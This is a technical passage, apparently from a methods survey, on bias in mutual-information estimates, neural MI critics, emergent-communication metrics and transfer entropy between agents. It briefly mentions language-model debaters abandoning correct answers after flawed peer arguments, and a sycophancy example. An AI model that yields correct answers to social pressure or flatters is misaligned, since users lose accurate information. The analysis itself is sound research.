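*Jeffreys pseudo-counts* add half an observation to every cell before MI is computed. They prevent zeros and make the estimate less variable in small tables. In the running example with 20 trials, they lower the estimate from 0.091 to 0.070 bits. In the ten-by-ten table, they add 50 imaginary trials, spread evenly, to the 100 real ones. This removes two thirds of the false MI for the receiver that ignores messages, but also more than half of the true MI for the receiver that follows them.

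Other methods avoid some of these assumptions. Quadratic extrapolation computes MI from the full data, halves and quarters, then extrapolates to an infinite sample. The Bayesian Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek (NSB) method starts from a prior that is roughly uniform over entropy. It was especially effective in the neural simulation by Ince and colleagues, but it can still be biased. *An information theoretic method to resolve millisecond-scale spike timing precision* reports that NSB estimates kept rising as the researchers divided the data into more bins, so they had to add a shuffling correction.

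Paninski showed that the common corrections can fail badly. With 1,000 samples from a million equally likely categories, the plug-in entropy is too low by about 6.9 nats. The Miller–Madow correction adds back about half a nat, and the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each observation left out in turn, adds back about one. The estimates also vary little from sample to sample, so ordinary error bars are narrow and centered on the wrong value. Paninski constructed an estimator with a guaranteed bound on its worst-case error, but he also proved that no estimator converges to the true entropy if the sample grows too slowly relative to the number of categories.

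To build a *permutation null*, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the cue labels across trials and recomputes MI each time. Shuffling breaks any link between cue and behavior but preserves how often each occurs. The p-value is the share of shuffles with MI at least as high as the observed value, and it needs no chi-square approximation. With 20 trials split evenly between conditions and five wrong answers in total, the only possible MI values are 0.010, 0.091 and 0.311 bits. About 30% of shuffles give at least the observed 0.091 bits, so the small version of the running example is even weaker evidence than the G-test suggested.

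Researchers often use the same shuffles to correct the estimate. In *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms*, the researchers subtracted the average of 100 shuffled values as the bias, and counted a neuron as informative only if its real value exceeded the largest shuffled one. Using shuffles as a test is safer than using them as a correction. Panzeri and Treves point out that shuffling creates combinations of values that are impossible in the real data, so the shuffled average can greatly overstate the bias. This is why subtracting it from the one-to-one receiver's 3.26 bits makes a good estimate much worse. Shuffle correction is most accurate when the true MI is low, which is also when correction matters most.

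The simplest safeguard for a small table is to report confidence intervals for the behavior rates. If an agent gives four wrong answers in ten trials under one condition and one in ten under another, the 95% Wilson intervals are 17% to 69% and 2% to 40%. These overlap, and rates within them are compatible with any MI from 0 to 0.42 bits. With 100 trials per condition and the same proportions, the intervals shrink to 31–50% and 6–17%, so the difference is clear. This method does not scale to a table with 100 cells, because a reader would have to interpret dozens of wide intervals.

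Comparing data sets of similar size also helps, as *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* recommends. The biases are then similar and partly cancel, but only if the agents use about the same number of categories.

### Repeated rollouts are not independent trials

All of these methods require the correct N, the number of independent observations. Rollouts of one task tend to resemble each other, so counting every rollout can make N too large. Suppose an experimenter has ten tasks, puts the cue in five of them, and runs each task 20 times. If the 200 runs were independent, an estimate of 0.014 bits would be significant. But if the outcome depends entirely on the task, there are only ten independent observations, and the bias formula gives 0.072 bits for an agent that ignores the cue. The experimenter would then often find a significant effect where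 none exists.

Partial dependence is nearly as harmful as complete dependence. If the outcomes of two rollouts of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, then 20 rollouts contribute about as much as two independent ones to a comparison between tasks. The experimenter should shuffle the cue between whole tasks, because shuffling it between individual rollouts breaks up the groups that cause the problem. A better design runs every task both with and without the cue, so that the experimenter can shuffle within each task and differences in difficulty cancel out.

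### What very few samples can support

No estimator of Shannon's MI is unbiased, meaning right on average, at any sample size. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) examines which alternatives exist. When nobody can check the truth, peer prediction pays people or programs for honest reports by comparing their reports with each other. If the payment is an unbiased estimate of a suitable measure of dependence, honest reporting maximizes the expected payment.

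Aznag and colleagues use "mutual information" for any measure that is zero when the two reports are independent and cannot increase when either party garbles its reports. Shannon's MI is one member of this class. They proved that no member has an unbiased estimator from three or fewer samples, except the trivial one that is always zero. For two-valued reports and four or five samples there is exactly one, up to a scale factor: *determinant mutual information* (DMI), which Kong introduced. If F is the two-by-two table of joint probabilities, DMI on a scale from 0 to 1 is

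16 × det(F)² = 16 × (F₁₁F₂₂ − F₁₂F₂₁)²

The expected value of any function of k samples is a polynomial of degree at most k in the probabilities. Shannon mutual information contains a logarithm and is not a polynomial, so no such function can estimate it without bias. A polynomial measure that is zero whenever two binary reports are independent must have the determinant of their joint probability table as a factor. Because the measure can never be negative and the determinant changes sign, the factor must be squared, which makes the degree at least four. Six samples allow an additional factor, and Aznag and colleagues give an example of a second measure.

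In the running example the determinant is 0.20 × 0.45 − 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.075, so DMI is 0.09. When half of the trials have the cue, DMI is the square of the difference between the two behavior rates. Rates of 65% and 35% therefore give the same DMI as rates of 40% and 10%, although their MI differs.

An unbiased estimator can still be far off in a single small experiment. Kong's estimator splits the samples into two halves, computes the determinant of the counts in each half, and multiplies the two. With four samples, the rescaled result can only be −4, 0 or 4, although the true value lies between 0 and 1. In the running example it would be 0 about 96% of the time. Aznag and colleagues derived a less noisy version that does not depend on the order of the samples, but no method can extract much information from four trials. Unbiasedness matters for payments, which add up over many rounds. A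 researcher who reports one number should care about the total error and may prefer a slightly biased estimate that varies less.

For larger tables, they report a later result by Kong that at least 2n samples are necessary when each side has n categories. DMI also has a weakness for these tables because it is zero for any table without full rank, including some with strong dependence.

Researchers who study the inside of a language model can generate almost unlimited data. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) compressed a model's activations into discrete codes and estimated the MI between codes by counting pairs. The paper treated the sampling error as negligible because there were far more samples than codes. However, the bias depends on the number of possible pairs, so the sample size should be compared with that number instead. One of the paper's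 experiments on ordinary text used 1,024 codes for one variable and 64 for the other, which gives 65,536 possible pairs. If all of them could occur, the bias would be 0.46 bits with 100,000 samples and 0.005 bits with ten million.

Their stronger evidence is that the plug-in estimate, the Panzeri–Treves correction and a Paninski-type estimator gave essentially identical values in every case they tested. The paper prints the Panzeri–Treves correction with the wrong sign, which would double the bias instead of removing it. But if the correction makes no visible difference with one sign, it wouldn't with the other.

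### Large values and continuous data

The bias formula does not apply directly to continuous variables, such as network activations. Every observed activation is unique, so in a plug-in table each one would perfectly identify the value it was paired with. One can sort the activations into bins, but with thousands of dimensions nearly every bin is empty. Neural estimators instead train a network, the *critic*, to score true pairs of observations higher than mismatched ones, then use the scores to compute a lower bound on MI.

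McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method can certify a large mutual information (MI) from samples without assumptions about the data's distribution. Suppose a method computes a lower bound on MI from N samples, and the bound holds with at least 99% probability for every possible distribution. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, the bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with at least 96% probability. A million samples can therefore certify no more than about 33 nats, or 47 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take around 90 trillion samples.

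The proof rests on a version of the birthday problem. If 1,000 draws contain no repeats, there are probably well over 100,000 possible outcomes, but the draws don't show whether there are a million or a trillion. For a sample of N draws, McAllester and Stratos take any distribution with very many outcomes and construct a second one that keeps the most common outcomes and spreads the remaining probability evenly over a number of outcomes proportional to N². The rare outcomes almost never repeat under either distribution, so the two samples have the same pattern of repeats. But the second distribution has an entropy of only about 2 ln N plus a constant. A valid lower bound on its entropy must stay below that value, and since the samples look alike, the bound must stay below that value for the first distribution too. MI cannot exceed entropy, so the same limit applies to lower bounds on MI.

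This theorem is not an obstacle for small tables, because a choice among ten messages can carry at most 3.32 bits, far below the limit. It also does not rule out accurate estimates under assumptions, such as normally distributed data. McAllester and Stratos propose training two predictive models, one of X alone and one of X given Y, and subtracting the second model's loss from the first's. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, but in their simulations it came closer to large known values than existing lower bounds did.

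InfoNCE, the training objective whose ceiling Papadopoulos and Psannis pointed out, has a stricter limit. The critic receives one observation and a batch of candidates, and has to pick out the observation's one true partner. The estimate is the logarithm of the batch size minus the critic's loss on this task. The loss cannot be negative, so a batch of 128 can never yield more than 7 bits, even if the true mutual information is 20 bits and there are millions of samples in total.

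Other critics use the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which has no such ceiling. For any scoring function f,

I(X;Y) ≥ average of f over true pairs − ln(average of e^f over mismatched pairs)

The exponential makes the second average depend heavily on rare mismatched pairs with very high scores. A sample of N pairs misses an event of probability 1/N at least a quarter of the time. When a sample misses these high-scoring pairs, the second term can be much too small and the estimate much too large. The best-known estimator of this kind is MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimator). The paper that introduced it claimed that the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof, and the corrected bound is exponential. Song and Ermon later showed that the variance of such estimators can grow exponentially with the true MI.

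### An audit of neural estimators

Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026), in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, tested these estimators on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as other language models learn from text. They wanted to know how much a model's activations reveal about how mutations at four sites of a protein combine. A first-order effect comes from a mutation at a single site, while a fourth-order effect arises only from mutations at all four sites together.

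Their earlier study had suggested that the model ESM-2 loses more of the higher-order information than of the lower-order information on the way to its final layer, with a contrast of −0.107 between the two. When they repeated the analysis with the same code, data and random seeds, the contrast shrank to −0.017, and its sign depended on how they formed the mismatched pairs. In one case they traced, the same software and seed gave an MI estimate of −0.064 on one machine and 0.623 on another with a different graphics processor. Estimates from a critic can be negative even though true MI cannot.

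Much of the instability came from the summary statistic. The earlier study divided the estimate at the final layer by the largest estimate at any layer, and the largest of many noisy values tends to be too large. The audit replaced this ratio with the difference between the average estimates for lower and higher orders. The standard deviation across three seeds, relative to the mean, fell from 0.54–14.2 to 0.06–0.34, depending on the pairing scheme. The figure of 14.2 exaggerates the improvement because the mean there was close to zero.

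They then compared four estimators using the plain difference. Positive values mean that the final layer had more lower-order than higher-order information:

| Estimator | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINE (original) | 0.209 | 0.143 | 0.284 |
| InfoNCE | −0.116 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| SMILE (limits the critic's scores for mismatched pairs) | 0.225 | 0.235 | 0.172 |
| Bounded Donsker–Varadhan (limits all scores) | 0.204 | 0.134 | 0.172 |

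Of the three alternative estimators, only InfoNCE was unstable. But MINE also kept its sign with the new statistic, while SMILE changed sign across seeds when the researchers went back to the old ratio. Changing the statistic therefore seems to have mattered more than changing the estimator. Even the stable estimators depended on the pairing scheme. The standard scheme gave on average 70% to 74% of the value that the same trained critic gave with other schemes.

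Stable estimates can still be inaccurate. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues generated artificial data with a known MI that lay along a single direction in a space of 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions, sizes chosen to match two other protein models. With 7,352 training examples, MINE, SMILE and the bounded estimator recovered on average only 20% to 29% of a signal of 0.59 nats, and 10% to 14% of one of 0.35 nats. They ranked the two signals correctly and gave similar values across seeds, so a user could not have detected the error from the estimates alone. A critic that received only the data along the true direction recovered 93% to 99% of the stronger signal. This shows that the data contained the information, but not whether the other critics failed because they had to find the direction or because their input had so many dimensions.

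The audit also includes ridge regression, a much simpler method that predicts the mutation effects as a linear function of the activations and involves no random training. On held-out data for ESM-2, it explained 98% of the variance in first-order effects and 82% in fourth-order effects, which supports the same ordering as the stable critics. The first-order result also suggests that those critics, too, missed much of the real signal. If the first-order effects were normally distributed, explaining 98% of their variance would require an MI of at least 2 nats, but the three stable critics gave estimates between 0.9 and 1.2 nats.

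## Communication: sending a signal and responding to one

Research on *emergent communication* studies whether agents that learn by trial and error to earn rewards come to use a channel whose messages mean nothing at the start. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) separates games in which communication is the goal from games in which it only helps with something else. In a referential game, which is the first kind, a receiver has to pick a picture out of several using only the sender's message, so a receiver that beats chance must be using the message. If the agents can also move, trade or collect things, a high reward may reflect good play rather than communication, so researchers measure the statistical dependence between messages and behavior.

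Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, split communication into two parts. An agent shows *positive signaling* if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows *positive listening* if its behavior changes when the message it receives changes. They call these definitions very loose, because most agents with a communication channel will satisfy them to some degree. Their formal definition of positive listening compares an agent's response to a real message with its response to an all-zero input. This baseline is risky, since a network may react to zeros only because it never received that input in training. Lowe and colleagues give the same warning about switching a channel off after training.

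### Four metrics, four small cases

*Speaker consistency* (SC) is the MI between an agent's message and its own next action. *Instantaneous coordination* (IC) is the MI between an agent's message and the other agent's next action. Both are computed from counts pooled over many games. *Message entropy* is the uncertainty about which message an agent will send, given what it observes. *Causal influence of communication* (CIC) requires the evaluator to intervene in each game by feeding the listener every possible message and recording its action probabilities. The evaluator computes the MI between message and action for that game alone, and CIC is the average over games.

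Four invented cases show how these metrics relate to signaling and listening. Each has two messages, two actions and two equally likely situations.

- **Coin flip:** The sender chooses its action by flipping a coin and announces it. In one situation the listener does best to copy the sender, in the other to do the opposite, and it always responds correctly.
- **Shared view:** Both agents see the situation. The sender's message and action follow from it, and so does the listener's action. The listener ignores the message.
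- **Private report:** Only the sender sees the situation. It reports what it sees and always takes the same action itself. The listener acts on the report.
- **Habit:** The sender always sends the same message and takes the same action. The listener ignores it.

| Case | Signaling | Listening | SC (bits) | IC (bits) | CIC (bits) | Message entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | yes | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
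| Shared view | yes | no | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Private report | yes | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Habit | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin flip simplifies Lowe and colleagues' counterexample to IC. In their version, the payoffs are random, one agent truthfully announces its action, and the other plays the best response. The listener's choice always depends on the message, but the best choice also depends on the payoffs. Across all games, each action is equally common after each message, so IC is zero.

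IC can also be high when the listener ignores the message, as in the shared view. In their summary of the metrics, Lowe and colleagues treat a positive IC as sufficient for positive listening. That holds only if nothing else links the message to the listener's action, but here both depend on the situation that the two agents see.

Message entropy is zero in three cases that have little else in common, and Lowe and colleagues conclude that it measures neither signaling nor listening. High entropy is also an unreliable guide to signaling. If a sender has two interchangeable words for each of two actions, there is one bit of uncertainty about which word it will use for a given action, but its message still identifies the action perfectly.

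The zero for CIC in the private report is more surprising, because the listener's action depends entirely on the message. CIC is zero because the published algorithm weights each message by the probability that the sender would send it, given the sender's observation. A sender that reliably reports what it sees has only one possible message in each game, so there is no variation in the message for the listener's action to depend on. Weighting all messages equally would raise CIC to one bit. Rare messages also lower CIC, though not to zero. If a sender raises an alarm at random in 1% of games and the listener always obeys, CIC is only 0.08 bits.

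### Signals that nobody used

Lowe and colleagues tested the metrics on agents that played *matrix communication games*. In each round, two agents see both of their payoff tables, which give each agent's reward for every combination of actions. One agent sends a message, the other reads it and sends its own, and then both act at the same time. Messages don't directly affect the rewards. The agents had 2, 4 or 8 actions and 4, 6 or 10 messages, and their interests only partly overlapped. They learned with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes a choice more likely when it earns more reward than expected.

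When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. They settled on a single action or, in games of pure conflict, cycled between actions, and SC never exceeded 0.015 nats. Lowe and colleagues then drew new random payoffs for every round, so that each agent would be less certain what the other was about to do. SC rose to about 0.2 nats in the 2×2 games, or 29% of the highest value possible with two actions. With random messages, it was 0.001 nats, close to the 0.0015 that the bias formula predicts for 1,000 test games. Message entropy fell, and a plot of the learned policies showed one agent clearly signaling its next action, so by the usual standards communication had emerged.

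The next experiment replaced every message with a random one before delivery, throughout training. The agents could not have learned anything from each other's messages, but SC between what they sent and what they did hardly changed:

| Training condition | SC, 2×2 games (nats) | SC, 4×4 games | SC, 8×8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random message delivered | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
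| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling messages this way is also a useful control for many other measures. Here it also left rewards almost unchanged in the 2×2 games, at 1.42 per round compared with 1.43 under normal delivery. So the agents signaled, but the signaling did not emerge from any benefit to them.

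The cause was that each agent's action and message outputs shared the same last hidden layer. Choosing good actions requires activations in that layer that a linear rule can separate into the cases that call for different actions. The message output also applies a linear rule to these activations. If the layer were a single unit with a value of +1 before action A and −1 before action B, almost any random weights from that unit to the messages would make some messages more likely before A and others more likely before B. This is why SC was nearly as high when the message output kept its random initial weights.

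Lowe and colleagues write that SC completely disappears with separate networks, which is roughly right for the 2×2 and 8×8 games. In the 4×4 games, however, 0.124 nats remained, about a quarter of the normal value and far more than sampling bias would produce. This is probably because both networks still take the same payoffs as input, so messages that depend on the payoffs will usually carry some information about actions that also depend on them.

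To find out why the listener did not exploit the accidental signal, Lowe and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to predict the opponent's action. Leaving out the opponent's message did not significantly reduce the probes' accuracy, because the payoffs already contained any information the message could have added. The payoffs play the same role as question difficulty did in the sycophancy example.

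The result also held for agents that remembered the last five rounds and learned with a different algorithm. For these agents, SC in 2×2 games was 0.169 nats normally, 0.195 with random delivery and 0.016 with separate networks. Lowe and colleagues conjecture that the same thing can happen, though they do not claim that it often does, wherever messages and actions share layers, as is common in reinforcement learning.

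They also considered inspecting the weights that connect incoming messages to the listener's network. If these weights are all zero, the agent cannot be listening. But large weights are poor evidence of listening, because in their experiments the weights for messages were about as large as those for payoffs, even though the messages had very little effect.

### A floor that mutual information cannot have

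Lowe and colleagues used CIC to check directly whether messages changed the listener's actions. They report the following values for 1,000 test games:

| Game | Lowest CIC | Average CIC | Games within 2% of the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 89.3% |
| 4×4 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 97.9% |
| 8×8 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% |

They say the lowest value occurs when changing the message has no effect on the action. But they define CIC as a mutual information, which would be zero in that case. The three values they report are ln 4, ln 6 and ln 10 (1.386, 1.792 and 2.303 nats), which are the logarithms of the number of messages the agents had. These values are also too high to be the mutual information between a message and an action in these games. That quantity can't exceed the entropy of the action, which is at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, for an agent with two actions, 1.386 for four and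 2.079 for eight.

The paper does not explain the floor, and a later definition does not have one. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, defines a version of CIC that covers several time steps. It is the drop in uncertainty about the receiver's action when the messages it receives are added to its history. This drop is zero for a receiver that ignores its messages.

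If the reported values are the true MI plus a constant, the averages correspond to effects of 0.022 nats, 0.005 nats and less than 0.001 nats. The 2% margin would then be fairly wide. In the 2×2 games it amounts to 0.028 nats. That is the MI when half of the messages lead to a given action 62% of the time and the other half lead to it 38% of the time. Some games that Lowe and colleagues counted as showing no effect could therefore have a noticeable one. The scrambling experiment does not depend on CIC, so it is the better evidence that signaling arose without help from listening.

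### A consistent speaker with nothing to say

Speaker consistency came from Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who defined it differently. Their score for an agent with message M and action A, averaged so that it lies between 0 and 1, is

½ × [average over m of (1 − H(A|M=m)/H_max) + average over a of (1 − H(M|A=a)/H_max)]

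H_max is the highest entropy that the number of actions or messages allows. Lowe and colleagues call this score a normalized version of their metric, but the two can give opposite results. The sender in the habit case has no uncertainty about its action given its message, or about its message given its action. If the averages cover only the messages and actions it uses, it gets the maximum score of 1, although the MI is zero. A less extreme agent, which sends one of two messages 95% of the time and independently takes one of two actions 95% of the time, also has zero MI but scores 0.71.

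The problem is the divisor, which is the highest possible entropy instead of the actual entropy. The uncertainty coefficient, which divides by the actual entropy, would be zero for the 95% agent and undefined for the sender with fixed habits. Jaques and colleagues found higher speaker consistency in agents that were rewarded for influencing others, and concluded that these agents' communication was more meaningful. But more repetitive behavior could also raise the score. The entropies of the messages and actions would help determine which explanation is correct.

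Jaques and colleagues also report stronger evidence from two games in which five agents collect apples and do better as a group if they cooperate. The message policy earned a reward when a message shifted another agent's action probabilities, while the policy for ordinary actions learned only from the game's own rewards. They argue that listeners would therefore respond only to useful messages. For most of training, groups with the influence reward collected more than groups without it. Agents that were influenced more also tended to earn more individually, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds. The correlations could partly reflect settings that made agents better at everything, but the higher group reward is harder to explain unless the messages were useful.

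The IC results are less clear. IC was close to zero in the baseline agents, and high in the influence-trained agents only when influence was at or above its average. An agent's influence exceeded its average in less than 10% of time steps. Jaques and colleagues conclude that listeners respond selectively, when a message is relevant to them. This is plausible, but the coin-flip case shows that pooling can hide such responses, so the baseline agents may also have responded to each other despite an IC near zero. Selecting the moments when messages had the most effect on the listener also makes a high IC in those moments more likely. Jaques and colleagues also report the highest IC of any pair of agents, which biases the value upward.

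### What later research kept

Peters and colleagues still list SC, IC and CIC among the standard metrics. They describe SC and IC as "fairly well established" but used less often than metrics of meaning, such as those that test whether similar objects get similar messages. They also include Message Effect, another intervention-based measure, which compares the listener's response to the actual message with its average response to alternative messages. The response includes both what the listener does and what it says next.

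The survey gives two formulas for speaker consistency. One is the MI between message and action, as in Lowe and colleagues. The other is the MI between the message and the agent's history of states and actions. Neither is the normalized score from the 2018 paper, so the name now covers three quantities. For the sender in the private report, these are zero, one bit and 0.5, respectively, so a value for speaker consistency is hard to interpret without its formula.

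Some researchers have made signaling a training goal. An algorithm in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) computes an agent's average message distribution and penalizes the agent when the uncertainty of its message in a given situation differs from a target. The MI between messages and situations is calculated from that distribution and that uncertainty. Such training may help agents discover the channel, but a high signaling score afterward mainly shows that the training worked and is no longer independent evidence that the agents had something to communicate.

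SC is still a reasonable measure of signaling. Positive signaling means that messages depend on observations or actions, and SC measures the dependence on actions. In the scrambled games, the messages did carry information about what their senders would do, so SC measured that dependence correctly, but it would be a mistake to call it communication. Lowe and colleagues consider SC useful for detecting signaling, but they count a positive value as sufficient rather than necessary, because an agent may report what it saw instead of what it will do.

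For some purposes, only signaling matters. A person who monitors agents by reading their messages wants to predict what the agents will do, and doesn't need to know whether other agents respond to the messages. For that person, 0.2 nats of information about a choice between two actions is useful however it arose, but it loses most of its value if the person can also see the payoffs.

Lowe and colleagues recommend combining several tests to detect communication as a whole. A higher reward with a channel than without one is strong evidence, provided researchers train both versions from scratch. This comparison can still miss communication when agents without a channel do equally well by settling on a convention.

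### Language-model agents: what they say and what they use

Agents built from language models start out with a shared language, but they can still fail to use the information they send each other. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) divide the problem into three parts: whether a message format can carry the necessary information (*sufficiency*), whether the sender selects the relevant facts (*selection*), and whether the recipient uses them correctly (*utilization*). Their tasks are artificial, so they can calculate the best possible prediction from any set of messages and compare the agents' predictions with it.

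The need for sufficiency is clearest in a simple example. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the customer received. If both connectors are equally likely, each agent can only say that there is a 50% chance of a match. Both reports are correct, but they never vary, so they carry no information. Exchanging the connector types would settle the matter. Chu and Shen measure such losses as a conditional MI,

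Δ = I(Y; U | S, P)

where Y is the answer, U all of the agents' private evidence, S what everyone knows, and P the probabilities that the agents should report. In the connector example, Δ is one bit, all of the uncertainty about the answer.

Here the name fits the formula well, because Δ is exactly how much worse the best possible prediction becomes, in average logarithmic loss, when the decision-maker receives the probabilities instead of the evidence. Chu and Shen also tested Δ against behavior. They varied it across nine versions of a task with noisy sensors and compared predictions from pooled probabilities with those of a model that saw all of the evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight language model, the observed penalty differed from Δ by at most 0.020 nats. A smaller model deviated more because it misestimated probabilities and misread evidence.

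In an experiment on selection, one agent had a table of yes-or-no entries and another had the code of the entry it needed. With only 64 tokens for messages, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the agent with the code spoke first. When the agent with the table had to send entries without knowing the code, they answered 74 correctly. Gemma, a smaller model from another family, left the code out of 32 of 50 exchanges and answered 35 correctly, about as many as expected if it got the 18 exchanges with the code right and guessed on the other 32. When a compact format let the whole table fit into the message, asking first was no longer an advantage.

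A reader can fail to use information even when it receives all of it. The Qwen 27B reader received a full table of 1,024 entries in compact form but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. With the same prompts and eight times the reasoning allowance, it answered all 25. The sample is too small to estimate the failure rate well, but the errors cannot be due to missing information. The MI between the table and the message would have been at its maximum in both runs.

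Utilization is also a stricter requirement than positive listening. A reader that looks up the wrong row still responds to the message, so CIC could be high while the answers are wrong. Positive listening can even do harm in debates between language models. Chu and Shen cite 2025 work by Wynn and colleagues in which agents gave up correct answers after reading flawed arguments from their peers.

Final accuracy alone often cannot show where communication failed. On HiddenBench, a test that Chu and Shen describe, groups whose agents each held part of the evidence reached 30.1% accuracy across 15 models, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all of it. The gap could come from facts that nobody mentioned or from facts that the group heard and ignored. Distinguishing between these requires checking which facts reached the decision-maker, then giving the same model all the evidence to see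 what it concludes.

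## Influence and information flow between agents

Agent X influenced agent Y if Y would have acted differently, or with different probabilities, had X acted differently and everything else stayed the same. "Information flowed from X to Y" is vaguer. Some researchers use it to mean influence, and others mean only that X's past helps to predict Y. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) distinguishes how much knowing the source helps to predict the destination from how much altering the source would change the destination.

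### Copies that never meet

Suppose two copies of a language model answer the same yes-or-no prompts in separate sessions. The model says yes 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 10% of the time on the other half. The copies then agree 82% of the time, and the MI between their answers is 0.32 bits, although neither can affect the other. The prompt is a common cause of both answers. Conditional on the prompt, MI is zero, because each copy samples its answer independently.

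In groups of copies that do talk to each other, common causes and influence are mixed. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, separated them with a control condition. Three copies of a model debated questions for several rounds. In the control, the copies reconsidered the same questions for as many rounds without seeing each other's answers. The dependence between the copies is expressed as a number of effective independent voters,

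n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the copies' correctness. After twelve rounds, on questions that had divided the copies at the start, three debating copies were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model. But copies without any contact were worth only 1.70 to 2.10. Comparing the debaters with three fully independent voters would have blamed the debate for all of the dependence, when much of it arose without contact.

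### From a time delay to transfer entropy

*Time-delayed MI* is the MI between X's last action and Y's next one. It takes into account that a cause comes before its effect, but it doesn't rule out a common cause that persists. For example, if the two copies discuss the same topic for a whole session, and the topic determines whether they say yes 90% or 10% of the time, one copy's last answer shares 0.32 bits with the other's next answer, in either direction.

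In 2000, Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed *transfer entropy* to remove such shared history:

T(X→Y) = I(Y's next state; X's past | Y's past)

Transfer entropy from X to Y measures how much X's past improves a prediction of Y that already uses Y's own past. Schreiber tested it on a simulated chain of chaotic systems in which each one affected only the next. At one coupling strength, neighbors settled into a regular alternation. The time-delayed mutual information between them was one bit, but transfer entropy was zero because each system's past already predicted its future. Transfer entropy against the direction of influence was consistent with zero at every coupling strength.

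How well this works depends on how much of Y's past one includes. In the example with a fixed topic, transfer entropy is still 0.09 bits when conditioning on only the last answer, but 0.007 bits with the last five, which nearly always reveal the topic. *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya, 2008) therefore defines transfer entropy with an unlimited history, which can only be approximated in practice. Longer histories also need more data. With five past answers and 1,000 observations, the plug-in bias alone is about 0.02 bits.

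Conditioning on more of the receiving agent's history does not remove the effect of a common cause that is new each time and reaches the agents at different moments. Suppose two copies of an agent get a new prompt every turn, and the second copy reads each prompt one turn after the first. The second copy's past contains no information about its next prompt, but the first copy's last answer does. Transfer entropy from the first copy to the second is therefore 0.32 bits, even though the copies never communicate. Schreiber noted that one can also condition on a common cause if it is known. He raised the same concern about his own data from a sleeping patient, in which transfer entropy was larger from heart rate to breathing than the reverse, and wrote that both signals could be responding to an external trigger.

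### Conditioning can add dependence

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, raised a different objection to transfer entropy, which applies even without a hidden common cause. In their main example, X plays 0 or 1 at random in every round. Y repeats its last action if X's last action was 0 and switches if it was 1, so Y's next action is the exclusive or of the two agents' last actions.

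Transfer entropy can attribute information to one agent when only the combination of both agents' pasts contains it. For example, Y's next action may have an entropy of one bit and be determined by X's and Y's pasts together, even though neither past alone helps to predict it. Transfer entropy from X to Y is then one bit, because X's past determines the action once Y's past is known. This suggests that X sends Y one bit per round. But Y's past also determines the action once X's past is known, so the same reasoning would attribute the bit to Y itself, and a single bit cannot have come entirely from each of them.

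Conditioning on Y's past removes information that both pasts provide, but it also adds information that they provide only together, so it does not simply subtract what Y's past contributes. Such added information is also why conditioning on difficulty could raise MI in the sycophancy example.

Transfer entropy can also be too low. In another example by James and colleagues, X and Y both act at random, and a third agent's next action is the exclusive or of their last actions. A checker that raises an alarm whenever two reports differ works this way. Changing either report always changes the alarm, but neither report alone helps to predict it, so the transfer entropy from each reporter to the checker is zero. A network diagram drawn from these values would show three unconnected agents. If we also condition on the other reporter, the value for each reporter is one bit. These values add up to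 two bits, but the alarm's entropy is only one bit, so they cannot be shares of the information either.

This critique applies more to the word "flow" than to "influence". In the two-agent example, X does influence Y, because changing X's action would change Y's next action. But transfer entropy can also be positive without any influence, as it is for the copies that read each prompt at different times. James and colleagues therefore overstate the connection when they write that a positive transfer entropy "certainly implies a kind of influence of X on Y".

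In *Modes of Information Flow*, James, Masante Ayala and colleagues (2018) later divided flow into three kinds. It is *intrinsic* if Y copies X's last random action, *shared* if the two alternate in lockstep so that either past predicts Y equally well, and *synergistic* in the exclusive-or case. Time-delayed MI is the sum of intrinsic and shared flow, and transfer entropy is the sum of intrinsic and synergistic flow. To isolate intrinsic flow, they borrowed an idea from cryptography. Suppose one person sees X's past, another sees Y's present, and an eavesdropper sees Y's past. Intrinsic flow is the rate at which the first two could agree on a key that stays secret from the eavesdropper. They estimated an upper bound on this rate by garbling Y's past in the way that minimizes the conditional MI. In the exclusive-or case, erasing Y's past brings the bound to zero.

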